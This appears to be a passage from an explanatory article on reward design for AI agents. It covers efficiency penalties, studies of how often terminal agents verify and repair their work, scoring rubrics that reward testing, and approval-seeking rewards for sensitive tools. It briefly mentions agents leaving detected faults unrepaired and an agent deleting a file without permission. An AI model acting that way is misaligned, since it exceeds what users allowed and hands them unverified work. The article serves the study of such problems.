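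A direct test would train two agents on the same tasks, one with the efficiency term and one without. It would then introduce silent failures, such as a booking tool that reports success without making the booking, and count how often each agent noticed them.

Many of the checks that agents now make may be unnecessary. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten command-line agents, which tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time. When a check flagged an error, the error was real 92.7% of the time, but the agents repaired only 49.4% of the solutions they had correctly identified as faulty. Their checks missed many other faulty solutions.

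*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents often verify more at higher effort settings without reliably getting better results. An efficiency reward could therefore remove many checks with little effect on results, but the number of calls doesn't show which checks an agent can safely drop.

### Rewarding checks directly

A developer can reward the checks that matter instead of relying on the outcome. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring guide for coding agents that takes points off for low-value calls and also treats missing verification as a kind of inefficiency. An agent gets 4 points for testing its work without being asked and none if the user has to do all the testing by hand. The guide therefore counts the user's time as a cost, which none of the four measures in the invented example would record if the user tested the code after the run.

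In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward requires an agent to ask for the user's approval when an ambiguous request involves a sensitive tool, and the agent may continue only if the user agrees. When the agent should simply act, the reward requires a valid tool call and no request for approval, which avoids teaching the agent to ask about everything.

Li and Shi recommend a similar combination for any requirement that a program can check. The developer penalizes violations, rewards compliance and keeps the outcome reward. An agent that deletes a file without permission would lose points even if the task succeeded, and asking first would earn points instead of counting as an extra call.

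A habit learned this way may not carry over to new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that small models trained to confirm risky actions could link the habit to the names of particular tools, and then lose much of it with tools they hadn't seen in training. One of the study's training methods therefore adds information about each tool's effects to its description, so that the model can decide whether to confirm based on what the tool does.
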